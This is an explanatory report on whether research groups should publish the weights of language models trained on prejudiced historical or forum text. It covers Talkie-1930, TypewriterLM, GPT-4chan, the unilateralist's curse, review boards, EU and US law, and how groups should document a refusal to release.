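A summary on daily.dev reported that the team would publish its training data, checkpoints and code, and use the access framework for sensitive content. A year after the announcement, there seems to be no public record of the team releasing the weights, either to approved researchers or to everyone. Luo and colleagues discuss Ranke-4B and thank Göttlich for helpful conversations, but they left the model out when they compared TypewriterLM with four other history models. This suggests the weights weren't generally available by June 2026, but Luo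 and colleagues don't explain the omission, and the Zurich team may have shared the weights privately.

By then the restriction could have prevented very little, because anyone who wanted a chatbot with early-twentieth-century views could download TypewriterLM, Talkie-1930 or GPT-1900, a model with 3.29 billion weights and a cutoff of 1900. A newcomer could also train one. According to a reader of the Zurich team's notes, the main training run for one cutoff took 16.5 hours on 128 processors, which would cost about $4,200 at $2 per processor-hour.

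### Talkie-1930 and TypewriterLM: open weights

Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released Talkie-1930 on 27 April 2026, and Digital Humanities Now's *Editors’ Choice* (2026) called it the largest historical language model so far. Willison's *Introducing talkie* (2026) describes one version that continues text and another for chat. Both have the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people use them for any purpose, including commercial ones. The developers had not released the training text, so outsiders could measure Talkie's prejudices but not trace them to particular books.

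Talkie's developers also put the chat version online for anyone to try. They had trained it on pre-1931 etiquette manuals, encyclopedias and letter-writing guides, then improved it using ratings from a modern language model. Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts* compared the result to an educated gentleman of the imperial era, "amazingly well-read, and yet full of bad ideas". The article's writer knew what Talkie was, but someone who read Talkie's output without knowing its source might take it less lightly.

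Radford had also worked on GPT-2, which is about as capable as Talkie on some modern tests. Luo and colleagues report that Talkie scored 49.8% and the full GPT-2 48.8% on a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. The different decisions don't show that Radford changed his mind, because the decision to withhold GPT-2 was OpenAI's as a company. OpenAI was mainly worried about convincing fake text, at a time when few similar models were public. Talkie was trained on no text from after 1930, so it is a poor tool for faking current news, and by 2026 propagandists could download far better ones.

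Luo and colleagues published TypewriterLM in June, again in two versions, together with their data. They acknowledged that the model might produce content people now find offensive. They promised "safety warnings and guardrails" in future public releases, but these would not apply to the version they had already published.

Guardrails would also be hard to reconcile with the model's purpose. Training the model to refuse prejudiced requests would add the modern values that Luo and colleagues had worked to keep out. They could instead put a separate filter between the model and the user, but anyone who downloaded the weights could omit it. They do not say which kind of guardrail they have in mind. A filter on a hosted chat service would provide a guardrail there without defeating the model's purpose, because historians could still examine the unfiltered weights.

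### Does the risk depend on the interface?

Of the four developers, only Kocur argues in detail for treating researchers and the public differently. Kocur writes that the risk "depends strongly on the interface", meaning how people reach the model. A researcher who downloads the weights with their documentation knows what the model is and chooses to study it, whereas a member of the public chatting with it may get an antisemitic statement without asking for one. Kocur therefore published the weights but recommended against offering the model as a public chat service without a filter and a visible explanation of what it is.

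The release was very open and included the complete training text of 294,369 documents and three checkpoints of each model: one after the first pass through the text, one shortly before the end of training, and the finished version. Other researchers can therefore see whether a prejudice appeared early or late in training. The weights have an Apache 2.0 licence and are distributed with the terms of use. It's unclear how far those terms could bind someone whose licence already permits any use, so they may be mainly advisory.

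Kocur put the full text on a site that allows deletion, rather than in a permanent archive, so that a document can be removed if somebody proves a claim to it. The weights are in a permanent archive, so Kocur can't withdraw them in the same way.

The autocomplete experiments described earlier partly support Kocur's distinction, since interactive suggestions influenced people more than static text did. But warnings made no difference in those experiments, so the visible explanation that Kocur recommends may help less than the filter. The filter is also hard to build, because modern classifiers misclassify old text and automated judges give conflicting ratings of what counts as prejudice.

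The obvious weakness in Kocur's argument is that anyone with the weights can build the interface. Luo and colleagues turned TypewriterLM into a usable chatbot with about a thousand sample questions and answers. A judging model chose its replies over those of GPT-1900 in 46.5% of comparisons. Once a developer publishes weights, other people can decide who will chat with the model, regardless of any recommendation.

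A chatbot based on Kocur's models would work poorly. The largest model can process only 1,024 tokens at once, including both sides of the conversation. That is roughly 470 words of Polish, since the training text averages about 2.2 tokens per word. *Mr. Chatterbox is a (weak) Victorian-era ethically trained model you can run* (Willison, 2026) describes an English chatbot that people can run on their own computers. It has 340 million weights, almost as many as Kocur's largest model, and learned from 28,035 books. In Luo and colleagues' test, it correctly recalled one event out of 492. Few people will rely on such a poor chatbot for long, but a better model would not have that protection.

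Kocur's argument is therefore much stronger for accidental harm than for deliberate misuse. A propagandist will take an afternoon to build a chatbot from the weights, but most people who might come across a finished chatbot will never download the weights themselves. Microsoft's release of DialoGPT without a decoder had the same weakness against determined users, but casual users matter more when the concern is bias.

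A group that accepts this reasoning could publish the version of its model that only continues text and withhold the version trained for chat. Kocur published only a text-continuation model, though there was no chat version to withhold. Talkie's developers instead published the chat weights and opened a public chat site. The Zurich team, which has both kinds of model, could give historians the uncorrected weights and let everyone else use a filtered chatbot hosted on the team's servers. That would also satisfy readers who mainly wanted to talk to someone from 1913.

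## Settling who should decide

Each of the four groups that trained models on historical text decided for itself how much to publish, and nobody outside the group could overrule it. Funders, conferences, websites and governments can influence a release, but a group that has trained a model can normally put the weights online without waiting for their approval.

### The case for leaving it to the group

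The group knows its model better than anyone else. Kocur chose the Polish periodicals, wrote the definition of prejudice and read the sampled passages, so a committee deciding on the release would have had to rely on Kocur's account of that work. A group can also act quickly if it finds a serious fault the day before a release, because it can postpone without waiting for anyone to call a meeting.

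The group's members put their names to the model, so they have to answer for it if something goes wrong. That gives them a reason to be careful, although the Zurich team's worries suggest it may make them more careful to avoid bad press than to prevent harm.

Scientific freedom is a stronger argument for letting groups decide separately. A body that can block prejudiced models could also block research on prejudice. The RedditBias study needed DialoGPT's weights, and a cautious committee might have told Microsoft not to publish them. Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, warn that restricting access too much can delay safety research and make power over AI more unequal. When groups decide separately, one group's excessive caution does less damage because another may publish a similar model.

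### The case against

The group may benefit from its own decision. Kembery and Reed point out that a company may choose a form of access because it brings in paying customers, even if it helps malicious users too. Companies can also profit from secrecy. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that companies with closed models stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones. By contrast, the chipmaker Nvidia benefits from every additional model that creates demand for its chips, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). University researchers have smaller stakes of the same kind, since publishing a model brings them more citations and a scandal could lose them their next grant.

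The people whom a model stereotypes usually have no say. Kocur alone judged which of the 32 passages were prejudiced, and nothing required Kocur to ask anyone from the groups that the passages described. Asking them might reveal an insult that the developer had missed, but it would not produce a single answer, because members of a group disagree.

Groups also apply different standards. Microsoft published DialoGPT's weights, but three months later Google would not even let the public chat with Meena, a similar model. Neither company said what rate of prejudiced output would have been acceptable.

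Finally, one group's release can defeat another's restraint. Leahy withheld a copy of GPT-2, and about two months later Gokaslan and Cohen published theirs.

### Ten groups with the same harmful model

The last problem can arise even if every group wants what is best for everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes several people who can each take an action that affects everybody. Each estimates the action's value to society and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. Some estimates are too high and others too low. If the action is harmful, one person who overestimates its value enough to go ahead can cause the harm. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in 1859, and one grazier, Thomas Austin, did.

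Suppose that ten groups independently hold the same harmful model, and that each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. Each group then has a 90% chance of judging correctly, and the chance that all ten do so is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. The chance that at least one group releases the model is therefore 65%. In general, for *N* groups that each err with probability *p*:

Chance of release = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

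If each group independently has a 10% chance of wrongly releasing a model, the chance that at least one does so is 19% with two groups and 88% with twenty. The chance rises even though no group has become more careless, because the most optimistic group effectively decides for all of them.

Bostrom and colleagues derive *p* from the size of the harm. In their main example, the errors follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A group makes the wrong decision when its error is larger than the harm, so a harm of 1.28 gives the 10% chance used above. If the harm is only 1, each group has a 16% chance of missing it, and with four groups the chance of a release is about 50%.

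"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" suggests that each group should consider what the other groups probably concluded, even if it cannot contact them. Careful bidders at an auction offer less than their own estimate of an item's value for a similar reason. The winner probably made the highest estimate, and the highest estimate is probably too high. A group about to release a model that others have kept private should likewise suspect that it has overestimated the benefits.

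Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, if good and bad actions are equally common, each of four groups should act only if its estimate is above 1, instead of above zero. This rule lowers the chance that someone releases the harmful model in the example from 34% to 4%. If the model were beneficial to the same degree, at least one of the four groups would still release it 98% of the time, because only one estimate has to be above 1. But a group that followed the rule when no other group had the model would withhold a beneficial model 39% of the time. The right amount of caution therefore depends on how many other groups have the model, which is hard to find out. The number of GPT-2 replications, for example, was uncertain.

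Bostrom and colleagues propose a wider principle, conformity, under which people in this position should become less likely to act alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes this principle, citing their own concession that historical experience does not clearly support it. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects to treating the curse as a flaw that affects all agents, however rational. Neither criticism changes the arithmetic, which still applies to groups that go by their own estimate and ignore everyone else's.

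The unilateralist's curse is probably weaker for bias than for misuse. Bostrom and colleagues assume that an action has the same value whoever takes it. This is roughly true of deliberate misuse, but the accidental harm from bias depends much more on who releases the model. A copy published by two students may reach few employers or schools, so a well-known developer could still prevent some harm by withholding its own version.

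### Five reviewers with a veto

A group could guard against its own optimism by giving each of several reviewers a veto, but this makes it more likely to block beneficial releases. If five reviewers each independently have a 10% chance of rejecting a beneficial release, the chance that at least one of them blocks it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

If any one reviewer can block a model's release, the most pessimistic reviewer makes the decision. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the reverse of the problem that arises when any one person can act alone, and compare it to the veto that each permanent member of the United Nations Security Council holds.

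A majority vote avoids most of these mistakes. At least three of the five reviewers would have to be wrong, and the chance of that is:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.9%

If the reviewers are as likely to misjudge a harmful model as a beneficial one, a majority would also approve a harmful model 0.9% of the time. With vetoes that would almost never happen, because all five would have to be wrong. If harmful and beneficial models are equally common, vetoes do better overall only when a wrong release is at least 47 times as bad as a wrong refusal. That could be true of a model that helps people make biological weapons, but that is much harder to argue about a model with ordinary stereotypes, especially if people already use something similar.

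### Shared information and correlated judgement

These results assume that everyone's errors are independent. Real groups read the same papers and use the same tests, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that all the judges reach one shared verdict half the time and judge independently otherwise, and that each judge is still wrong 10% of the time.

| How judges reach their verdicts | Ten groups release a harmful model | Five reviewers with vetoes block a beneficial one |
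|---|---|---|
| Always independently | 65% | 41% |
| With one shared verdict half the time | 38% | 25% |
| Always with one shared verdict | 10% | 10% |

Correlation lowers both figures without making anyone better informed. If ten groups all rely on the same faulty benchmark, their agreement is no stronger evidence than one group's opinion. Correlation also makes a majority vote less reliable. If five reviewers are each wrong 10% of the time, their majority is wrong 0.9% of the time when their errors are independent, but 10% of the time when they always agree.

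Sharing information can do more because it can make each judgement more accurate. If exchanging test results halved each judge's chance of error to 5% and the errors stayed independent, the 65% would fall to 40% and the 41% to 23%. The ten groups could also average their estimates. If their errors were independent, the average would wrongly favour releasing the harmful model about once in 40,000 cases. Real groups would do much worse, because averaging does not remove errors they share.

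Information about bias is safer to share than information about some other dangers, because a bias score or a few thousand sample outputs can do little damage. Bostrom and colleagues note that disclosure is sometimes the action in dispute, as with instructions for a weapon. Even when sharing is safe, the groups have to know about each other, and companies may not want to reveal what they are building.

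Bostrom and colleagues also warn that people may still disagree after they have shared everything. Kocur's five judging models disagreed even though they had the same passages and the same definition of prejudice. Groups that exchange evidence may therefore agree on what a model writes but still disagree about whether to publish it.

### Checklists and university review

Several outside bodies can influence a release, or prevent it altogether. They differ in what they can compel.

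| Who decides | When they can act | What they can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Conference | When authors submit a paper | Answers to a checklist, on pain of rejection |
| University review board | Before a project gets its grant | A plan to reduce harm |
| Hosting platform | Before or after someone uploads a model | Removal from its own site |
| Other researchers, through shared norms | At any time | Nothing, though public criticism can be costly |
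| The developer's own access policy | Before and after release | Whatever its managers are willing to enforce |
| Government | Whenever the law allows | Tests, documents, fines or withdrawal from sale |

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, requires authors to complete a checklist with every paper. One question is whether they have described safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse, such as pretrained language models and scraped datasets. Suggested safeguards include usage rules, access restrictions and safety filters. Authors may answer "no" if they give a good reason.

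The checklist's safeguards question is about misuse. Unfair treatment of particular groups comes under a separate question about a paper's effects on society, so authors can discuss bias there without explaining how they will release the model. The conference also has little control over when a model is released, because authors can upload the weights before any reviewer reads the paper, and rejecting the paper would not undo the release. There seems to be no public count of how many authors have changed a release because of the checklist.

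University ethics boards mostly protect people who take part in experiments, and training a model on web pages usually involves no participants. Stanford University created its Ethics and Society Review to consider harm to everyone else. Researchers who apply to a participating grant programme must describe the risks their project poses to society and to groups within it, and how they will reduce them. A panel of academics from different fields may ask for changes, and the researchers get no money until they complete the process.

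In 2021 the board's designers reported on its first year with a large AI grant programme. Of the researchers they surveyed, 58% thought the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. The survey was small, so the 95% confidence interval for that figure runs from 37% to 77%. The survey also measured the researchers' opinions rather than whether the review reduced harm.

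The panel often raised harm to minority groups and the way datasets represented people, so this kind of review covers dataset bias. It takes place before the model exists, early enough to change the choice of training text. But nobody can yet measure what the model will write, so a group would need a second review to decide on release.

### GPT-4chan: one developer, one platform and an open letter

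On 3 June 2022, Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, published a video about GPT-4chan, which he called "the most horrible model on the internet". The model imitated users of "Politically Incorrect", a 4chan board where people often express racist, antisemitic and misogynist views. Kilcher had made it by further training GPT-J, an open-weight model from EleutherAI, on posts from the board. The posts came from a public dataset called "Raiders of the Lost Kek", according to *Automated Trolling*, a university teaching case.

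The Gradient (2022) describes what Kilcher did next. He used the model to run bots on the same board without telling its users. The bots wrote more than 30,000 posts in a few days, half of them within 24 hours. Some users were confused at first, but the number of posts soon gave the bots away. Kilcher then published the weights on Hugging Face, released code for running the model on a server, and set up a website where anyone could try it, but he kept the bots' code private. The model card warned that the model was very likely to produce hate speech and strongly advised against deploying it without strict limits.

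Critics objected to both the bots and the open weights. In *Decision to Post*, a discussion KCramer started on the model's Hugging Face page, one user accepted the idea of training on 4chan but asked why Kilcher had let the model post unfiltered. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and safety researcher, argued that no ethics board would have approved an experiment that exposed teenagers to such posts without their consent. Oakden-Rayner wanted researchers to apply for the weights and sign an agreement, as they do for some medical data. Another user tried the model with four harmless tweets, got something offensive three times, and guessed that about 20,000 of the bots' posts were toxic. Four trials are far too few to support that estimate, since by Wilson's formula three out of four is consistent with any rate from 30% to 95%.

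Kilcher's main defence was that the release added no harm. He asked Oakden-Rayner to "point to an actual, concrete instance of harm" that people could not have caused with GPT-2, GPT-J or a list of swear words. He also said that withholding the bot code left the hardest part to would-be imitators, since most websites require users to log in and even 4chan had blocked him. He told The Verge that people on the board expected both bots and very bad language. Fortune (2022) reports that Kilcher had warned people the model was "quite vile" but thought the experiment had opened a discussion about how people interact with bots.

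Kilcher was right to ask what the release added, since anyone could already download GPT-J. But The Gradient points out that GPT-4chan was ready to produce hate speech without further training, which saved work for anyone who wanted to harass people. Its rate of prejudiced output, *p* in the earlier formula, was probably much higher than GPT-J's rate, *q*. Kilcher also could not infer much from the lack of a documented victim a few days after the release.

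Kilcher also argued that GPT-4chan had scientific value because it scored slightly better than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. The Gradient found this unconvincing, since all these models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice version. GPT-4chan may have scored higher only because it had lost some misconceptions and guessed more randomly. The weights could still have helped researchers who detect hate speech, but Kilcher could have sent those researchers a copy on request.

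Hugging Face changed its mind twice. Kilcher had contacted the company before releasing GPT-4chan, when it had no way to restrict downloads to approved users. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the bot experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" but said the company had left the weights up after much internal debate. His reasons were that the model card gave clear warnings, that Hugging Face had switched off the feature for trying the model on its page, and that the model might help researchers understand text that other models also learn from. After more criticism, the company quickly released a feature for gating models and applied it to GPT-4chan. Soon afterwards it disabled access completely.

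People had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times by then. One user had put the weights on the Internet Archive, and others shared copies elsewhere. Hugging Face had acted within days, which is fast compared with a conference or a legislature, but it could control only its own site.

On 21 June, Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford circulated an open letter condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan, and 360 people had signed it by 5 July. The signatories accepted that there could be good reasons to train a model on toxic speech, such as learning to detect it, but objected to the bots that had posted deceptively on 4chan. They included Antonis Papasavva, whose team had published the dataset that Kilcher used. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* called a mass letter against one independent researcher unnecessary.

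The letter also complained that AI researchers had no shared norms for releasing models. A month earlier, Liang and colleagues had called for such norms in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models* (2022) and proposed a review board to help developers decide which outside researchers should get access. Such norms do not restrain someone who does not mind disapproval, and The Gradient found messages suggesting that Kilcher had partly expected the negative reaction. Norms work better on people who want jobs, grants or collaborators in the field.

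Prejudice in the training text was a main reason for restricting GPT-4chan, along with fear of deliberate misuse. The restriction is therefore a precedent for withholding a model because of its data, but an unusual one. Kilcher chose a hateful forum on purpose, whereas most developers take in prejudiced text as part of a general collection from the web. Much of the anger was also about the bots, which he could have run without publishing the weights.

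### Company access policies

Large developers could make their decisions more predictable by publishing rules in advance. Kembery and Reed found that companies' decisions about access were often "ad hoc, opaque, and lacking in empirical support". They cite Meta's chief executive, who said the company would not open-source a model if doing so became irresponsible, but did not say how Meta would decide.

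One proposal is for each company to publish a policy that includes tests of what people can do with each form of access, an assessment of different kinds of users, and commitments about when it will grant or withdraw access. For bias, a company could test the model's weights on their own as well as the hosted product. It could also treat a historian differently from an employer that uses the model to rank job applicants.

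Such a policy would help with inconsistency, because outsiders could compare a decision with the rule. It would do less about conflicts of interest, since the company writes, interprets and can change the rule. Kembery and Reed also focus on dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, so a company could adopt their proposal in full and still have no limit on social bias.

### European law

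The European Union AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but a recall cannot retrieve every downloaded copy.

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of open models are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the weights and their licence lets people use, modify and share the model freely. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". Developers of models with systemic risk do not get the exemption, and must also test their models and reduce serious risks.

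Bias gets little attention in the rules for ordinary open models. The technical documentation is supposed to cover methods for detecting biases in the training data, where applicable, but open developers do not have to write it. The public summary lists the main websites a developer scraped, so it has the same limits as OpenAI's list of GPT-2's sources.

Many research groups fall outside these rules. The Act exempts models built solely for scientific research, and the Commission's guidelines use 10²³ training operations as a rough lower limit for a general-purpose model. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per weight for each token of text. Talkie-1930, the largest of the historical models, has 13 billion weights and 260 billion tokens of training text, so one pass through the text would take about 2 × 10²² operations, a fifth of the limit.

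The Act deals with bias more directly when someone uses a model for a sensitive purpose. Hiring software counts as high-risk, and its developers have to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination. This approach places the main duty on whoever builds the hiring product, who knows what it is for, but it doesn't settle whether a group with a biased base model should publish it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules.

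### The 2026 dispute in the United States

The American argument over open weights in 2026 was about national security and competition with China. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces it to Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that nearly matched the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered measures against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories that it accused of copying American models through distillation.

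On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter urging policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". They acknowledged that developers lose control of weights after releasing them, but argued that open models increase competition and let more people look for faults. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August. OpenAI and Google signed only after their absence became news, according to Masnick (2026) in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*.

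Anthropic did not sign, but said it had never advocated a ban. It proposed mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. It also spoke well of industry proposals that would exempt less capable models developed by universities and start-ups. Masnick was sceptical, noting that Anthropic had never released an open-weight model and arguing that restrictions would push developers towards foreign tools.

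Neither the letter nor Anthropic's statement mentions social bias. The letter's argument about letting outsiders find faults still applies to bias, as does Anthropic's view that testing should determine whether open models are riskier. But Anthropic's list of tests does not include one for bias.

The government's framework is just as narrow. An executive order in June allowed officials to examine certain models before release. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that the White House told companies in August that testing would be voluntary and would cover closed American models with the most advanced cyber capabilities, but not American open-weight models. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that the administration had still not published the framework.

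The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026) describes legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports on a Senate draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws, which could matter for bias because states have written some of the American rules on it. Since January 2026, for example, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against protected groups. Federal discrimination law would still apply if the draft displaced the Illinois rule.

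By mid-October there was no general ban on Chinese open-weight models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) described a narrower response that included procurement bans. In December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open weights (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). A ban would have affected bias only indirectly, by changing which models people use.

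### Dividing the decision

Most teams with a biased model will have no outside body to decide whether to withhold it, but they can still avoid deciding entirely alone. A team can keep the final say and let other people judge the evidence, including people from the groups the model writes about. A majority vote of five readers is less likely to be swayed by one unusually strict or lenient opinion, provided the readers judge the passages separately before discussing them.

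The group should also ask other developers with similar models what they have found and whether they plan to publish. If several have decided against release, the group has a reason to check its own results again. None of this has to take much time. Four more readers could each have spent about an hour rating the same 32 Polish passages as Kocur.

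## Recording the decision and reviewing it

A group that decides to withhold a model should publish a statement that lets outsiders check its reasons and apply for access. The statement needs six parts, which can fit on one page. A group can easily write any of these parts in a way that sounds responsible but commits it to nothing.

| Part | Too vague to check | Checkable |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | "Ethical concerns" | Which harm, to whom and in which uses, and whether bias is the sole reason, one of several or a minor one |
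| Bias results | "The model may be biased" | The rate and its uncertainty, the prompts, the definition of prejudice, and the same test on a model people could use instead |
| What is available instead | "See our paper" | Links to the code, the saved outputs and any hosted version, with a date until which that version will stay unchanged |
| Who may apply | "Qualified researchers" | The conditions, including whether students and independent researchers qualify |
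| How the group judges applications | "On reasonable request" | Who decides, by what criteria, within how many days, and who hears appeals |
| Review | "We may release it later" | A date, and the result that would change the decision |

The group can test its stated reason by asking whether it would publish the model if someone removed the bias. If it would still withhold it, because it fears misuse or hopes to sell the model, then bias isn't the main reason and the group should say so.

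Kembery and Reed similarly recommend that a large company's report on an access decision include the circumstances in which the decision would change. They also want definitions precise enough for outsiders to notice when a company breaks its own rules, and they criticise OpenAI's 2023 safety framework for mentioning "trusted parties" without criteria for who counts as one.

### Model cards and dataset documentation

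A group can take much of the statement from documents that researchers already write, such as the model card. Kocur, who documented the Polish models in this way, also describes two kinds of dataset documentation. A data statement explains where the text came from and why the developers chose it, and a datasheet covers why they made the dataset, what it contains and how they collected it. A group can publish all three documents without releasing the weights. These documents also help outsiders decide what to test. For example, someone who learns that a third of the text came from one forum can look for that forum's prejudices.

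Many model cards contain little about bias. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 498 had a card, but only 183 cards contained a keyword related to harmful bias or to models becoming too alike. Even those cards often just warned that the model "may generate harmful content" and didn't describe any test. Popular models were no better documented than others. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found sections on bias and fairness in about 60% of 100 model cards, but the sections were often superficial.

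A card may give a figure but omit how it was measured. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem*, had one of Alibaba's Qwen models write about Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations. For each of four kinds of writing task, they recorded how often stereotyped words appeared in texts about whichever group fared worst. The rate was 4% for personnel memos, 6.5% for descriptions of job applicants, 13% for notes on an incident at work and 23% for stories. An auditor with a 5% limit would pass the model only on the memos.

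Each rate comes from 200 texts, so chance could explain the gap between 4% and 6.5%, but not the gap between 4% and 23%. The scoring was crude because a word list can't distinguish a story that repeats a stereotype from one that mocks it. The result still shows why a group must publish its prompts along with its score.

Vladimirova and colleagues propose a "Fairness Card" with eight mandatory fields:

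1. the model and its version
2. its intended uses
3. the harms in question, and who defines them
4. the social groups compared, including combinations such as Muslim women
5. the test procedure, including prompts, sampling settings and how the testers count refusals
6. the scoring method and any pass mark
7. the corrections tried and their side effects
8. a plan for monitoring the model after release

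A developer that can't share some of its data should say what it is holding back, why, and who has seen it. Vladimirova and colleagues admit that a developer could still choose flattering prompts. A group that wants an excuse for secrecy might be tempted to do the opposite and report only the stories.

The Fairness Card is meant for releases and claims of improved fairness. Like the older documents, it has no place to record the reasons for a refusal, the rules for applicants or a date for reconsidering the decision.

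### The agreement for sharing GPT-2

With gated access, a contract can determine what an approved researcher may do and publish. OpenAI summarised its contract for GPT-2 in the 2019 report by Solaiman and colleagues. It had no standard application process. It negotiated at length with prospective partners and ended up with four institutions, each of which received the model, a secure interface for generating text with it, or both.

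| Subject | Main terms | Effect on someone studying bias |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Internal research on language processing, for uses listed separately for each partner, and no commercial use | A partner approved to study detection might need new permission to study bias |
| Sharing | No passing the model to third parties, and no publishing derivative works without permission | A journal's reviewer could not rerun the test |
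| Reporting | An update every four weeks and a written report at the end | OpenAI would hear of problems before the public |
| Publication | The manuscript goes to OpenAI 30 days before submission, and OpenAI may refuse approval only on safety grounds | OpenAI could delay or block a paper |
| Liability | Significantly limited for OpenAI, unlimited for the partner | A small university or an independent researcher might not dare to sign |
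| Ending | At the end of the evaluation period, or earlier if either side gives 30 days' notice | A study could lose access before it was finished |

The restriction on publishing made some sense when the concern was misuse, because a paper on generating propaganda could teach readers how to do it, but findings about bias are much safer to publish. A group that withholds a model because of bias could reasonably ask to see a manuscript in advance and correct factual errors, but it should not be able to block the paper.

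Solaiman and colleagues recognised that negotiating every agreement separately would not work for large numbers of researchers. They suggested vetting people once and giving them access to several models on the same terms, and pointed to similar arrangements for genetic data. They also warned that each additional partner makes a leak more likely. But a leak matters less when the concern is bias, as with LLaMA, so a group worried about bias can approve more people than OpenAI did.

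### Materials "on request"

Some groups may skip the contract and write that the weights are "available on request". Researchers in other fields have often failed to keep such promises. In *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*, Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak looked at every article that 333 open-access journals from the publisher BioMed Central published in January 2019. In 1,792 of the papers, the authors had written that they were willing to share their data. When asked for it, most didn't reply. Only 254 (14%) did, and nearly half of those, 122 (6.8% of the total), supplied the data.

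Medical data can contain details about patients, which authors may have to remove before sharing. Model weights are usually finished files that take little work to send. But privacy can't be the whole explanation for not sharing, because astronomers are also reluctant to share code. *Practices in source code sharing in astrophysics* (2013) reports that when the editor of a code library asked authors to make their programs public, about 66% did not answer, 20% refused and 13% agreed. These authors had not necessarily promised to share anything, and the editor wanted public release rather than a private copy. *Prevalence and predictors of data and code sharing* (Hamilton, Hong and colleagues, 2023), a review of 105 studies in medicine, found that private requests for code succeeded between 0% and 23% of the time.

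The closest evidence comes from language technology, where Ranathunga, de Silva and colleagues (2024) found in *Shoulders of Giants* that more than 30% of the papers they analysed had not released promised materials. Promised code was the easiest to find, followed by language models. This suggests that model weights may be easier to obtain than medical data, although a promise to publish is different from a promise to answer requests.

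The 6.8% figure is a poor forecast of how often groups will share model weights on request. The true rate could be higher because weights are easy to send, or lower because a group that withholds a model already has a reason to refuse. Until a group shows that it answers applications, outsiders should treat "available on request" as no access.

According to an account published by COPE, the Committee on Publication Ethics, part of the problem is that people disagree about what makes a request "reasonable" and who may refuse it. A group can avoid this by sending applications to a permanent office, such as the university library, instead of to a student who will soon graduate. The group should also set a deadline for replies and publish how many applications it has received, granted and refused.

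### Signs that a decision has gone wrong

Outsiders should be suspicious if a group's reason for withholding a model keeps changing. New evidence can justify a change, so the group should date each version of its statement and keep the old ones online. But if the group cites bias, corrects it and then gives a different reason for withholding the weights, bias was probably not its main reason.

A missing review date is also a bad sign, because a temporary refusal can then become permanent without the group having to defend it. OpenAI said it would discuss GPT-2 again in six months and did, whereas Google set no date for Meena and apparently never released the weights.

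If the group leaves applications unanswered, it has in effect refused access while taking credit for offering it. Publishing the counts also helps readers distinguish a pattern of unanswered applications from one slow reply, which may be an accident.

The clearest warning sign is a company that cites bias as its reason for withholding a model while selling access to it. An employer who pays to rank applicants with that model exposes them to the same bias that supposedly made its release unacceptable. The company's position is consistent only if the hosted version includes a correction that people could remove if they had the weights. In that case, the company should publish test results for the model with and without the correction. A university has the same conflict of interest if its researchers withhold a model and then license it to their own start-up.

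### A worked case

In this invented example, four university researchers train a model with one billion weights on 20 billion tokens of English from 40 web forums. Their paper makes three claims:

- The model scores 71% on a test of slang, compared with 64% for the best open-weight model of its size.
- It writes more prejudiced text than that model.
- Most of the prejudice comes from three of the forums.

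The researchers give both models the same 3,000 everyday prompts, none of which mentions a social group. They use a word list to find the continuations that mention one, and five readers judge these separately using a written definition of prejudice. A majority of the readers finds 90 of the forum model's continuations prejudiced, or 3.0% (95% range 2.4% to 3.7%), and 30 of the other model's, or 1.0% (0.7% to 1.4%).

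Anyone who wants a small English model can already download the other one. The researchers guess that in a year their forum model would produce 200,000 outputs that would otherwise have come from the other model, and 20,000 that nobody would otherwise have generated. By the formula for added harm, release would add 4,600 prejudiced outputs a year. The volumes are guesses, but release would add prejudiced outputs whatever the volumes were, because the forum model produces them at a higher rate.

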